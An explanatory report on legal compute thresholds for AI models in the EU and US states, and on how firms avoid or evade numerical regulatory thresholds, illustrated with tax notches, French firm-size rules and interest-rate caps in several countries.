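# Circumvention of AI compute thresholds and who bears the cost

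## What are compute thresholds, and which AI laws use them?

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, set in law, above which the developer of an AI model takes on legal duties. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that the developer's chips perform while fitting the model to its data. Lawmakers use thresholds to separate a small group of very large models from the many smaller ones. As of December 2026, the European Union and California have thresholds in force, and New York and Illinois have enacted thresholds that take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government had one for just under fifteen months, until President Trump revoked the executive order that contained it.

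Laws have long used numerical limits like compute thresholds. Governments cap the interest on loans, make banks report cash deposits above a set sum, and exempt small firms from rules that bind large ones. Anyone burdened by such a limit has a reason to get to the other side of it. Some do so, lawfully or unlawfully, and other people often bear the consequences. How strong that reason is for AI developers depends on what the threshold measures and what happens to a developer that crosses it.

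### How to count training compute

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Export controls on AI chips limit performance, which is closer to the car's speed, while the laws on AI models use total training compute. These totals are so large that the laws write them as powers of ten. The figure 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much.

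The usual estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

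Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's main threshold of 10^25, and a bit more than a third of the 10^26 threshold in the American laws. EU law therefore initially presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", while California law does not count it as a "frontier model". Meta would have had to train a model with the same number of parameters on about 41 trillion tokens to cross the American threshold.

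*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains how to estimate training compute from the hardware. This method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chip's top speed, and the share of that speed the run achieved. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B lists about 31 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, each with a top speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, that would be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 therefore implies that the chips ran at about a third of their top speed, which is believable for a run of this size. Checking that the two methods agree is one way the study discusses to verify the figure a developer declares.

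The formula is an approximation. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so N should count only those. The formula also describes a single training run, whereas the laws add other work to the total and differ in what they add.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, and they use compute as a proxy for that. The case for this proxy starts from scaling laws, measured relationships between the compute used to train a model and the model's error on data it has not seen. As compute rises, the error falls smoothly, and ability at real tasks improves less evenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, but the skill appeared at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP and improved with more compute. Some researchers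 think such jumps result from all-or-nothing scoring. The article responds that this kind of scoring is often the kind that matters, since a sum is either right or wrong.

Compute thresholds also have practical advantages. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, whereas a capability test needs a finished model. A company that rents out chips could in principle check the figure without seeing the developer's code. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities, individual researchers and most small companies without the law having to name them. Erben and colleagues judged that other available metrics did worse in these respects.

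But a developer that can work out a run's compute in advance can also redesign the run to stay below the threshold.

The law journal article recommends compute as a filter that triggers a closer look, and Erben and colleagues would use it to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models at any time. Neither work treats it as a measure of danger in itself. Erben and colleagues advise against using compute to track a fixed level of ability over the years. They also found that the link between ability and pre-training (the long first phase of training, where most of the compute used to go) has weakened. Models now gain ability from reasoning at length before they answer and from training data that other models generate. Compute is therefore a worse proxy now than when legislators first adopted it, but the laws still use it.

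### The rules in December 2026

| Law | Line | Main duties above the line | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data | Since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Also notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Since 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
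| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency report, incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same two lines | As California, with faster incident reports and a filing and fee for large developers | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same two lines | As New York, plus a yearly outside audit for large developers | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
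| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Reports to the Commerce Department | October 2023 to January 2025 |

The EU's compute threshold is the lowest of the main ones and the least rigid. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of 27 July 2026), a model falls into the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning roughly that it matches the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. In the same notification, the provider can argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also place a model in the class when its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP.

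The extra duties require the provider to test the model, including with adversarial tests designed to provoke unwanted behaviour, and to assess and reduce EU-wide risks. The provider also has to report serious incidents and protect the model and the machines it runs on. These duties apply even if the provider releases the model under an open-source licence.

A lower threshold of 10^23 comes from Commission guidelines and only indicates which models count as general-purpose. It applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission links the figure to models of about one billion parameters with large training sets. By the formula, training a one-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens takes almost exactly 10^23. Llama 3.1 405B used about 380 times that much compute. Because Meta released that model before August 2025, the Commission's timetable gives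 it until 2 August 2027 to bring the model into compliance.

California's law has a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or started to. When frontier developers release a new model, they must all publish a short transparency report that covers such things as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury or death, within 15 days of discovering it.

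The statute places heavier duties on large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. The statute's civil penalty, at most $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers. A company with a very large model but modest revenue therefore has duties under the statute but doesn't face that penalty, so the revenue threshold matters at least as much as the compute threshold.

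New York's RAISE Act is now nearly the same as California's law, but it began differently. The version the legislature first passed had no revenue test. It covered developers that had spent $100 million on compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and it prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments then replaced the whole article. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definitions almost word for word, shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also requires large developers to file a statement identifying themselves and their owners, and to share the cost of the office that supervises them. That office has opened registration,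 and the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor Pritzker signed the first American law to require outside safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the filing, the fee and the 72-hour incident reports from 2027, and the framework and the audit from 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or be paid according to the audit's result.

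All three states use the threshold of 10^26 operations from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes the order as the first real-world example of a compute threshold. The order required companies to report to the Commerce Department on training runs above that threshold, on how they protected the resulting models from theft, and on the results of safety tests. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

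Compute for the most notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to figures in the same article. At that rate, the tenfold gap between Europe's threshold of 10^25 and America's 10^26 is only about a year and a half of growth.

### Duties and licences

Most of these thresholds trigger duties. A developer that crosses one may keep training and selling its model if it writes the required documents, files the required reports and, in Illinois, pays for an audit. A licence requirement, by contrast, forbids an activity until an authority permits it. For example, American export controls require a licence to ship advanced chips above certain performance limits to restricted destinations.

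New York and Illinois have moved slightly in that direction. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share of the costs. But the section includes no step where an official examines the model and can refuse it. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the assessments it owes.

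The difference affects how hard people will try to avoid a threshold. A developer that stays under a duty line saves the cost of the duties and avoids the risk of a penalty. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of that revenue. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows heavier fines on these providers, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Where a licence is necessary, a refusal means losing the whole value of the sale or the model, and even an approval takes months. Companies will therefore probably make small adjustments to avoid a line that leads to paperwork, and try much harder to avoid one that leads to a ban. This prediction is inferred from the size of the stakes, and a company that fears bad publicity or a damaging audit may care about a duty line more than the penalties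 suggest.

Legislators have moved back and forth along this scale. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required safety protocols and a means of full shutdown before training began, with penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The Future of Privacy Forum describes SB 53 as its pared-down successor. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends the lighter model as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A proposed second RAISE Act in New York would be stricter, requiring independent audits and possibly limiting AI companies' computing resources, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). A limit on compute would give developers a far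 stronger reason to circumvent the law than a duty to publish a report would.

### Avoidance, evasion and threshold drift

There are three ways a model can end up outside a rule that seems meant for it, and they call for different remedies. Suppose a company plans to train a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on 45 trillion tokens. By the formula, training would take 1.09 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the American threshold.

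Avoidance means lawfully arranging one's affairs so that a rule does not apply. The company cuts its training data to 40 trillion tokens, which lowers total training compute to 9.7 × 10^25 operations. This is below California's threshold, so the company has no obligations under that law for this model. It doesn't need to conceal anything, and legislators who object to the result have to change the rule.

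Evasion means breaking a rule and hiding the breach. For example, the company would be evading the rule if it trained on all 45 trillion tokens, recorded only 40 trillion, and filed no reports. The rule is adequate in this case, and the problem is detecting the breach. "Circumvention" covers both avoidance and evasion.

Threshold drift occurs when a threshold loses coverage because technology changes, even though nobody is trying to escape it. Research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* found that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that rate holds, a developer could match the company's original model with about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP nine months later, and with roughly a tenth of the original compute after two and a half years. Better auditing would not help, because nobody has misreported anything.

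A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more developers will pass 10^26 operations, including some well behind the leaders. The law firm Orrick raises this prospect in its *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The threshold then covers models that are no longer exceptional and misses efficient ones that can do what the first regulated models did. Which of these is a failure depends on whether the law is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day or models above a fixed level of danger.

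Compute thresholds are easier to update under some laws than others. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when technical progress makes that necessary. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but it can only recommend changes. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change the definitions by regulation, but the final version leaves that to the legislature.

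## Why do sharp thresholds invite avoidance, and how is the cost passed on?

A compute threshold is what economists call a notch, a point where a small increase brings a sudden jump in cost or duties. In California, a few percent more training data can turn an unregulated model into a frontier model. Much of what economists know about notches comes from tax systems, where records cover very large numbers of people.

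### Notches and bunching

Under most income taxes, the higher rate applies only to income above the bracket boundary, so a taxpayer who earns a little more always takes home a little more. Economists call this kind of boundary a kink. Pakistan's income tax in the mid-2000s had notches instead, because each bracket's rate applied to the taxpayer's whole income. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied the records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return there between 2006 and 2008.

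A hypothetical schedule of this kind taxes incomes up to 500,000 rupees at 5 percent and the whole of any larger income at 7 percent. Someone who earns exactly 500,000 keeps 475,000. Someone who earns 501,000 keeps only about 465,900, and would have to earn more than about 510,750 to keep more than 475,000. Nobody who understands the schedule should choose an income between 500,000 and 510,750, because they could keep more money and work less by earning exactly 500,000. Kleven and Waseem call this range the dominated region.

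People who would earn more than that region covers also respond. Someone who would otherwise earn 515,000 rupees keeps only about 3,950 more than at the line for earning 15,000 more, and may decide that the extra work isn't worth it. At some income above the line, a marginal taxpayer is indifferent between earning that income and moving down to the line. Everyone who would have earned between the line and that income moves down to the line. This produces bunching, an unusual cluster of taxpayers just on the favourable side of the line, with a gap above it.

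Kleven and Waseem measured the response by counting taxpayers in narrow income bands and fitting a smooth curve to the bands well away from the line. They extended the curve across the bands near the line to estimate how many people would have been in each without the notch. The surplus below the line is the excess mass, and the shortfall above it is the missing mass. Suppose the curve predicts 50 taxpayers per 1,000 rupees of income, and there are 1,000 more people just below the line than it predicts. At that density, 1,000 people would span 20,000 rupees of income, so the marginal taxpayer gave up roughly that much to stay below the line.

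Taxpayers clearly bunched below the notches, but many did not respond at all. In the dominated regions, where people would have gained by earning less, about 90 percent of wage earners and 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed stayed where they were. People with filing experience were less likely to make this mistake, which suggests that many taxpayers didn't know about the jump in tax. AI developers with lawyers and detailed compute budgets are less likely to overlook a threshold.

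The self-employed bunched heavily at the notches even though, by the same estimates, ordinary changes in tax rates have little effect on their earnings. A notch can therefore produce a large response from people who are not very sensitive to cost. When Pakistan let wage earners choose a schedule with kinks in 2008, the bunching at the old notches disappeared, which is part of the case for graduated duties.

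The method began in tax research, and *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) describes its spread to other fields. In principle, it works for any numerical threshold, such as one based on a bank's total assets. But it needs a large population, and too few developers train models near 10^26 FLOP for anyone to fit a reliable curve.

### When a developer stops short

The marginal taxpayer's choice has a direct equivalent for a company near a regulatory line. The company stops short when:

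gain from crossing < cost of the duties − cost of staying below

The gain from crossing the threshold is the extra profit from the larger model, before subtracting the cost of any duties. The cost of staying below is what the developer spends to do so, such as on legal advice and engineers' time to redesign the training run. It excludes the lost profit, which is already counted in the gain from crossing.

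These figures are invented. A training run of exactly 10^26 FLOP costs $300 million. Each extra 1 percent of compute costs $3 million and brings in $4.5 million of revenue, a gain of $1.5 million. The duties cost $10 million over the life of the model, and redesigning a run to stay below the threshold costs $2 million.

| | Planned run of 1.3 × 10^26 | Planned run of 1.02 × 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
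| Gain from crossing | $45 million | $3 million |
| Result if the developer crosses and pays for the duties | +$35 million | −$7 million |
| Result if it redesigns the run and stays below | −$2 million | −$2 million |
| Better choice | Cross | Stop short |

The developer breaks even when the gain from crossing the threshold is $8 million, which corresponds to a run about 5 percent over it. Developers planning larger runs will cross it. These duties cost about 3 percent as much as the training run, so only developers whose planned runs fall in that narrow band above the threshold have a reason to avoid them. If a developer's planned runs grew as fast as those of the most notable models did up to 2024, they would pass through the band in about two weeks.

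If the duties cost $100 million instead, the band would extend to runs 65 percent over the threshold. A licence requirement would extend it much further.

A company can find a legal duty affordable simply because it is large. Microeconomic Insights' *Why small isn't always beautiful* notes that very productive French firms grow past a costly labour-law threshold and absorb the expense. In California, compliance costs a large developer the most for its first frontier model, since it won't have to write a new risk framework from scratch for the next one.

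### Who ends up paying

A company that crosses the threshold and pays to meet the resulting duties may not bear the cost for long, because it can raise its prices or pay its suppliers and staff less. Economists use the word "incidence" for who ends up bearing a cost, as opposed to who is legally charged with it. In general, the party with the fewest alternatives bears the most.

Economists measure alternatives with elasticities. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent, and the supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers cut their output when the price they receive falls by 1 percent. In a competitive market, if a rule adds a small cost to every unit sold, then:

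buyers' share of the cost = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Suppose a service sells for $100 and a new rule adds $1 to the cost of each sale. Sellers can easily move into other business, so their elasticity is 2. Buyers have few substitutes, so theirs is 0.5. The buyers' share of the added cost is 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80 percent. The price rises to $100.80, and sellers keep $99.80 after paying the extra dollar. Buyers then purchase 0.4 percent less (0.8 × 0.5) and sellers offer 0.4 percent less (0.2 × 2), so the market still balances. If the two elasticities were swapped, buyers would pay only 20 cents of the dollar.

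Buyers bear the same share of the dollar whether the law collects it from them or from the seller. If they paid it directly, they would pay the seller $99.80 and still be 80 cents worse off.

The formula fits AI duties only loosely, because the cost of many of them does not grow with sales. A yearly audit costs the same whether the developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A developer that already charges its most profitable price can't recover a fixed cost by charging more, so its owners pay at first. Customers may pay later if the cost drives smaller developers out of the market and the remaining ones face less competition.

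### French firms and the 50-employee line

The best-known attempt to measure this concerns French labour law. Once a firm has 50 employees, it must set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007, and bases its main estimates on 41,067 manufacturers that had 10 to 1,000 employees in 2000.

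The number of French firms spikes at 49 employees and drops sharply at 50. In most countries, the number of firms falls steadily with size, in a straight line on a logarithmic chart. In France, the line breaks at 50 and continues at a lower level, so there are fewer large firms than the pattern among smaller ones would suggest. Garicano and colleagues used the size of this downward shift to estimate that the duties add 2.3 percent to the cost of each worker.

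They also checked the condition for stopping short. They estimate that a firm just willing to cross the threshold grows to about 59 employees and bears about €13,900 in regulatory costs. In accounting data, firms of that size earn about €13,500 more profit than firms with 49 employees, which is very close to the estimated cost.

The estimated loss to the economy depends heavily on how far wages can fall. If they can fall freely, the loss is 1.3 percent of GDP, nearly all of it the cost of the duties themselves. If minimum wages and union agreements stop wages from falling all the way, some people lose their jobs and the loss rises to about 3.4 percent. Garicano and colleagues treat the second case as the realistic one for France.

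Workers lose the most in both cases. The study does not state their share of the cost, but its results imply it. With flexible wages, the duties add about 2.3 percent to labour costs at firms above the line, and wages fall by 1.8 percent across all firms, which offsets 78 percent of the increase. In the realistic case, wages fall by only 1.3 percent, which offsets 55 percent, but unemployment also rises, and workers' expected earnings drop by 3.9 percent. Small firms pay the lower wages but do not have the duties, so their profits rise by about 5 percent. Their employees therefore bear part of the cost, even though the duties were never meant to cover them.

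These results assume that, without the rules, the straight line would continue unbroken past 50 employees, and that firms obey the law. The loss estimate also counts everything firms spend on the duties as waste. A later article, *Size-based regulations and firm growth* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2017), explains that if workers valued the duties at nearly what they cost, employers could pay lower wages in exchange and would have little reason to stay small. Wages don't drop at 50 employees, which suggests that workers value the duties little, though rigid French wages could produce the same pattern. The article adds that the duties may have unmeasured public benefits.

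The treatment of unemployment is probably the weakest part of the estimate. Garicano and colleagues set how far French wages can fall by choosing the value at which the rules explain the entire gap in long-run unemployment between France and the United States, 2.6 percentage points, which is a lot to attribute to one set of duties. Two other methods gave similar values for wage flexibility, which lends the choice some support. But a 2013 version of the study put the loss at less than 1 percent of GDP with flexible wages and more than 5 percent with rigid ones.

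*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) raised a more basic challenge. The spike appears in the headcounts that employers write on their tax returns, but it vanished when the researchers recalculated those headcounts from payroll records, which are much harder to manipulate. The share of firms that declared too few employees jumped from about 50 to 70 percent at the threshold, and firms were especially likely to declare exactly 49, whatever their true size.

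Firms had little to lose by declaring a false headcount, which did not affect their tax bill and brought no tax penalty. The declared headcount was also often the only public figure for a firm's size, so a union looking for firms without a works council had to rely on it. The share of firms with an active works council, or trying to elect one, rose from about 25 to 60 percent once the declared headcount passed 49. The accompanying working paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022), found signs that the threshold had little effect on firms' growth, and concluded that its economic cost may be smaller than earlier studies estimated.

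Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting mattered much, because France employed 2,190 inspectors in 2009 and workers' average hours rose just below the threshold, as they would if firms were stretching their existing staff instead of hiring. They also saw a fainter break in payroll data, and their estimate of 3.4 percent of GDP depended more on the shortage of larger firms than on the spike. But Askenazy and colleagues matched the definition of headcount exactly and found no break, so much of the spike was probably evasion rather than avoidance, and the estimate is probably too high. A regulator who saw declared training totals cluster just under 10^26 would have the same problem, because developers could have cut either their training runs or the figures they reported.

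### Four kinds of cost

The French dispute is partly about which costs to count. There are four, and it helps to keep them apart:

- Compliance costs are what companies spend on carrying out the duties, such as writing reports and paying auditors.
- Circumvention costs are the resources that go into escaping the duties, such as legal advice, redesigned training runs or a second set of records.
- Distortion costs are the losses when companies near the line make worse choices than they otherwise would, such as leaving a good job unfilled or training a smaller model than customers want.
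- The remaining cost is the harm that the rule was meant to prevent, when it happens because the rule did not apply or a company broke it.

Distortion can be hard to see in a count of firms. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) estimates that French regulation of this kind lowers innovation by about 5.4 percent, mainly because firms innovate less and partly because there are more small firms. The loss was confined to incremental improvements.

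The invented developer with the smaller planned run shows how the four costs trade off. It avoids $10 million of compliance costs by stopping below the threshold, but spends $2 million on circumvention and gives up $3 million of profit (the distortion), so it comes out $5 million ahead. If its customers lose nothing from the smaller model, society is worse off only if the duties would have prevented more than $5 million of expected harm. If the developer had instead trained the full model and lied about it, there would have been no distortion, but the public would have had a slightly more capable model and none of the protection. Threshold drift can cause the same harm without anyone spending money on circumvention.

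Companies initially pay the first three costs and may pass some of them on, but the harm falls on other people from the start. In France it fell on employees who should have had a works council, and under an interest-rate cap it falls on the borrowers the cap was supposed to protect.

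## How have lenders got round interest-rate caps, and which borrowers paid?

An interest-rate cap is a legal maximum on the price of a loan, usually meant to protect people who have few other ways to borrow. Older caps are called usury laws. Caps are still common. *Interest Rate Caps, Competition, and Strategic Borrowing* (Narayanan, Suri and Bharadwaj, 2026) cites a 2014 survey in which nearly half the countries of Sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America had one. Lenders have had centuries to find ways round caps, and economists can use bank records to follow what happened to the borrowers.

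### One loan under a cap

Suppose someone wants to borrow $500 for a year (the figures are invented). Checking the application and collecting the repayment costs the lender $60, whatever the size of the loan. The lender also pays 5 percent for the money it lends and expects to lose 8 percent to borrowers who don't repay, which adds $65. The loan therefore costs the lender $125, or 25 percent of the amount lent. If the law caps interest at 15 percent, the lender can charge only $75 and loses $50.

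| Lender's response | What happens | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | There is no loan | The borrower, who goes without or finds dearer credit |
| Add a fee | $75 of interest plus a $50 "application fee" | The borrower, who pays $125 |
| Lend larger sums | The smallest loan is now $3,000 | The borrower, who pays $450 of interest or goes without |
| Tie in another product | A shop lends at 15 percent and raises the price of its fridges | Credit customers, and cash customers if they pay the same price |
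| Use an exempt lender | A bank outside the cap makes the loan and takes $10 for its trouble | The borrower, who pays $135 |

Larger loans can be profitable because the $60 cost is fixed. Each dollar lent brings in 15 cents of interest and costs 13 cents, which leaves 2 cents towards the $60, so the lender breaks even at $3,000. Lowering the cap to 14 percent leaves only 1 cent and doubles the break-even loan to $6,000. If the lender expects to lose 11 percent on a riskier borrower, each dollar costs 16 cents and brings in only 15 under the 15 percent cap, so a loan of any size would lose money.

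The shop can spread the cost across all its customers. If half of them pay cash and the shop charges everyone the same price, raising the price of each fridge by $25 covers the $50 shortfall on each credit sale. Cash customers then pay half the shortfall on loans they didn't take.

Lenders can use fees and tied products to get round a cap only where the law doesn't count those charges as interest. Some caps, including the American one for military borrowers and the British one for payday loans, count nearly every charge.

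### Larger loans in London and shop credit in Arkansas

In 1714 the British Parliament lowered the maximum legal interest rate from 6 to 5 percent. *Interest Rate Restrictions in a Natural Experiment* (Peter Temin and Hans-Joachim Voth, 2008) uses the ledgers of Hoare's Bank in London to compare loans made before and after the change. The average and smallest loans both became much larger. People without good social connections found it harder to borrow, and loans backed by collateral, which had been declining, became prominent again. As the arithmetic above would suggest, a cut of one percentage point was enough to push the bank towards bigger and safer loans. We can't tell from one bank's ledgers where the people it turned away went next.

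Richard Peterson (1983), in *Usury Laws and Consumer Credit*, compared consumers in Arkansas with consumers in states that had looser interest-rate limits. Arkansas's constitution then capped interest at 10 percent, well below the limits in most other states. Peterson found that people in Arkansas did not have much less credit overall, but they relied less on cash loans and more on credit from shops and dealers, who could recover the cost of lending in the price of the goods. The total amount of debt was therefore a poor guide to whether the cap had made credit cheaper. States differ in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a before-and-after study of a change in the law.

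More recent caps have produced the same responses elsewhere. *Do Interest Rate Controls Work?* (Alper, Clements and colleagues, 2019), a study for the International Monetary Fund, collects examples from a World Bank survey. Fees and commissions multiplied in Armenia, Nicaragua, South Africa and Zambia. The average loan grew in Bolivia, Ecuador, South Africa and Zambia, and illegal lending increased in Japan and the United States. In Peru, a cap affected 26 percent of small-business loans. *The Distributional Effects of Lending Rate Caps* (Burga, Céspedes and colleagues, 2024) found that the banks most exposed to it made fewer small loans and more large ones, and so kept their market share while their interest rates fell by 23 percent.

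### Chile: a small saving and many fewer loans

From December 2013, Chile lowered its interest-rate cap on consumer loans of less than about $8,000 in steps, by roughly 20 percentage points over two years. The cap on larger loans stayed about the same, so Cuesta and Sepúlveda (2021), in *Price Regulation in Credit Markets*, used those loans as a comparison group. From the bank regulator's records of more than 3.3 million loans, which included each borrower's credit history, they measured how small loans changed relative to larger ones as the cap fell.

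Average interest rates on the affected loans fell by 9 percent, or 2.6 percentage points, and the average monthly payment fell by $3.26. The number of loans fell by 19 percent, or about 151,000 a year.

Cuesta and Sepúlveda split borrowers at the median predicted risk of default. The riskier half got larger price cuts, because banks had been charging them more, but they also lost more loans.

| | Safer borrowers | Riskier borrowers |
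| --- | --- | --- |
| Average interest rate, loans under $2,000 | Down 2.1 points | Down 4.3 points |
| Number of loans under $2,000 | Down about 12 percent | Down about 34 percent |
| Estimated loss per potential borrower, all loans | $38.70 a month | $130.29 a month |

Lending fell mostly because banks rejected applications, though riskier people also applied less often. Madeira (2019), a separate study of the same reform, compared consumers whose rates would have been just above the new cap with similar consumers just below it. Being above the cap reduced the chance of getting credit by 8.7 percent on average.

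Chilean banks seem to have rarely split large loans into several small ones, even though the cap was higher for small loans and splitting would have let them charge more. Over 98 percent of borrowers took only one loan in any month in which they borrowed, and that share did not change after the reform. Instead, interest rates bunched just below the new cap, and banks turned away many of the people they could no longer charge enough.

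The estimated losses in the last row of the table come from a model in which people apply for a loan if its expected value, given the likely price and the chance of approval, is worth the trouble of applying. Banks then bid for each borrower, and the bank with the lowest costs wins and charges the price at which its closest rival would break even. The model measures consumer surplus, the difference between what a loan is worth to a borrower and what the borrower pays for it.

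On average, the reform cost each potential borrower $82 a month, or 3.5 percent of average income. About 82 percent of them lost an average of $100 a month, while 16 percent gained an average of 32 cents. Bank profits fell by 18 percent. Cuesta and Sepúlveda's September 2021 revision of the paper lowered the average loss to 2.5 percent of income but still found that riskier borrowers lost more.

These dollar amounts look too high. In the original model, only about one potential borrower in five applied for a loan in a year, so a loss of $82 a month for everyone is more than $400 a month for each applicant, while the average loan payment was only about $250 a month. The figures are this large partly because applicants, especially risky ones, did not seem to respond much to price. In the model, this implies that they valued loans very highly, but people who are desperate or don't understand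 what a loan will cost would also respond little to price. The fall in the number of loans does not depend on that assumption, and it was nearly three times as large among riskier borrowers.

### Kenya: what one exempt lender changed

In September 2016 Kenya capped interest on bank loans at four percentage points above the central bank's policy rate, then 10.5 percent, which made the cap 14.5 percent. About 60 percent of outstanding loans had higher rates. The law also set a minimum interest rate for savers, which remained in force until 2018.

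Alper and colleagues compared surveys of Kenyan banks from just before the cap and a year after. Credit to small and medium-sized businesses, which had been growing by about 5 percent a year, fell by about 10 percent. Lending to households and large companies kept growing at roughly the same pace as before. Credit in Kenya had been slowing since 2014, so the cap did not cause all of the weakness. But the sudden gap between small businesses and other borrowers is hard to explain without the cap.

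The number of borrowers fell by about 27 percent while the average loan grew by about 47 percent. Together, these changes imply that total lending rose slightly, which would have hidden the drop in borrowers from anyone watching only the total. Banks also moved money into government debt, which paid about as much as a capped loan and carried less risk. Their lending to the public sector grew by over 25 percent in about a year, compared with 2 percent for the private sector, so the government benefited from a law meant to help small borrowers.

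Alper and colleagues found no evidence that borrowers dropped by banks had found credit elsewhere. Microfinance institutions and savings cooperatives, which the cap did not cover, grew no faster than before. Lending by mobile phone kept growing, but more slowly.

One mobile lender, the Commercial Bank of Africa's M-Shwari, did gain from the cap. It charged 7.5 percent for a 30-day loan, equivalent to 90 percent a year before compounding. When the bank sought approval for the service, it called this charge a "facilitation fee", while its main rivals, KCB and Equity Bank, called their charges interest. The cap cut the rivals' rates from between 6 and 9 percent a month to about 1.1 percent, but M-Shwari's stayed at 7.5 percent. M-Shwari had launched in 2012, so the bank probably did not choose the name to escape this particular cap, but the exemption still depended on the name, since the fee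 served the same purpose as interest.

Narayanan and colleagues used daily records for almost 10,000 M-Shwari customers to compare the 46 days before the cap began with the 46 days after. On a typical day before the cap, 1.8 percent of customers had a loan, and that share rose by about a tenth afterwards. Most of the increase came from customers with poor credit scores. Borrowing rose only slightly among the quarter with the best scores, and that increase could have been due to chance.

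Narayanan and colleagues conclude that riskier customers turned to M-Shwari because its capped rivals had stopped lending to them, while some of the safest moved to the rivals' cheaper loans. A lender confirmed to them that the capped banks had become choosier, but they had no records from those banks and inferred the switching from M-Shwari's records alone. The inference also fits the slower growth in mobile lending overall, because M-Shwari could gain customers while its rivals lost more.

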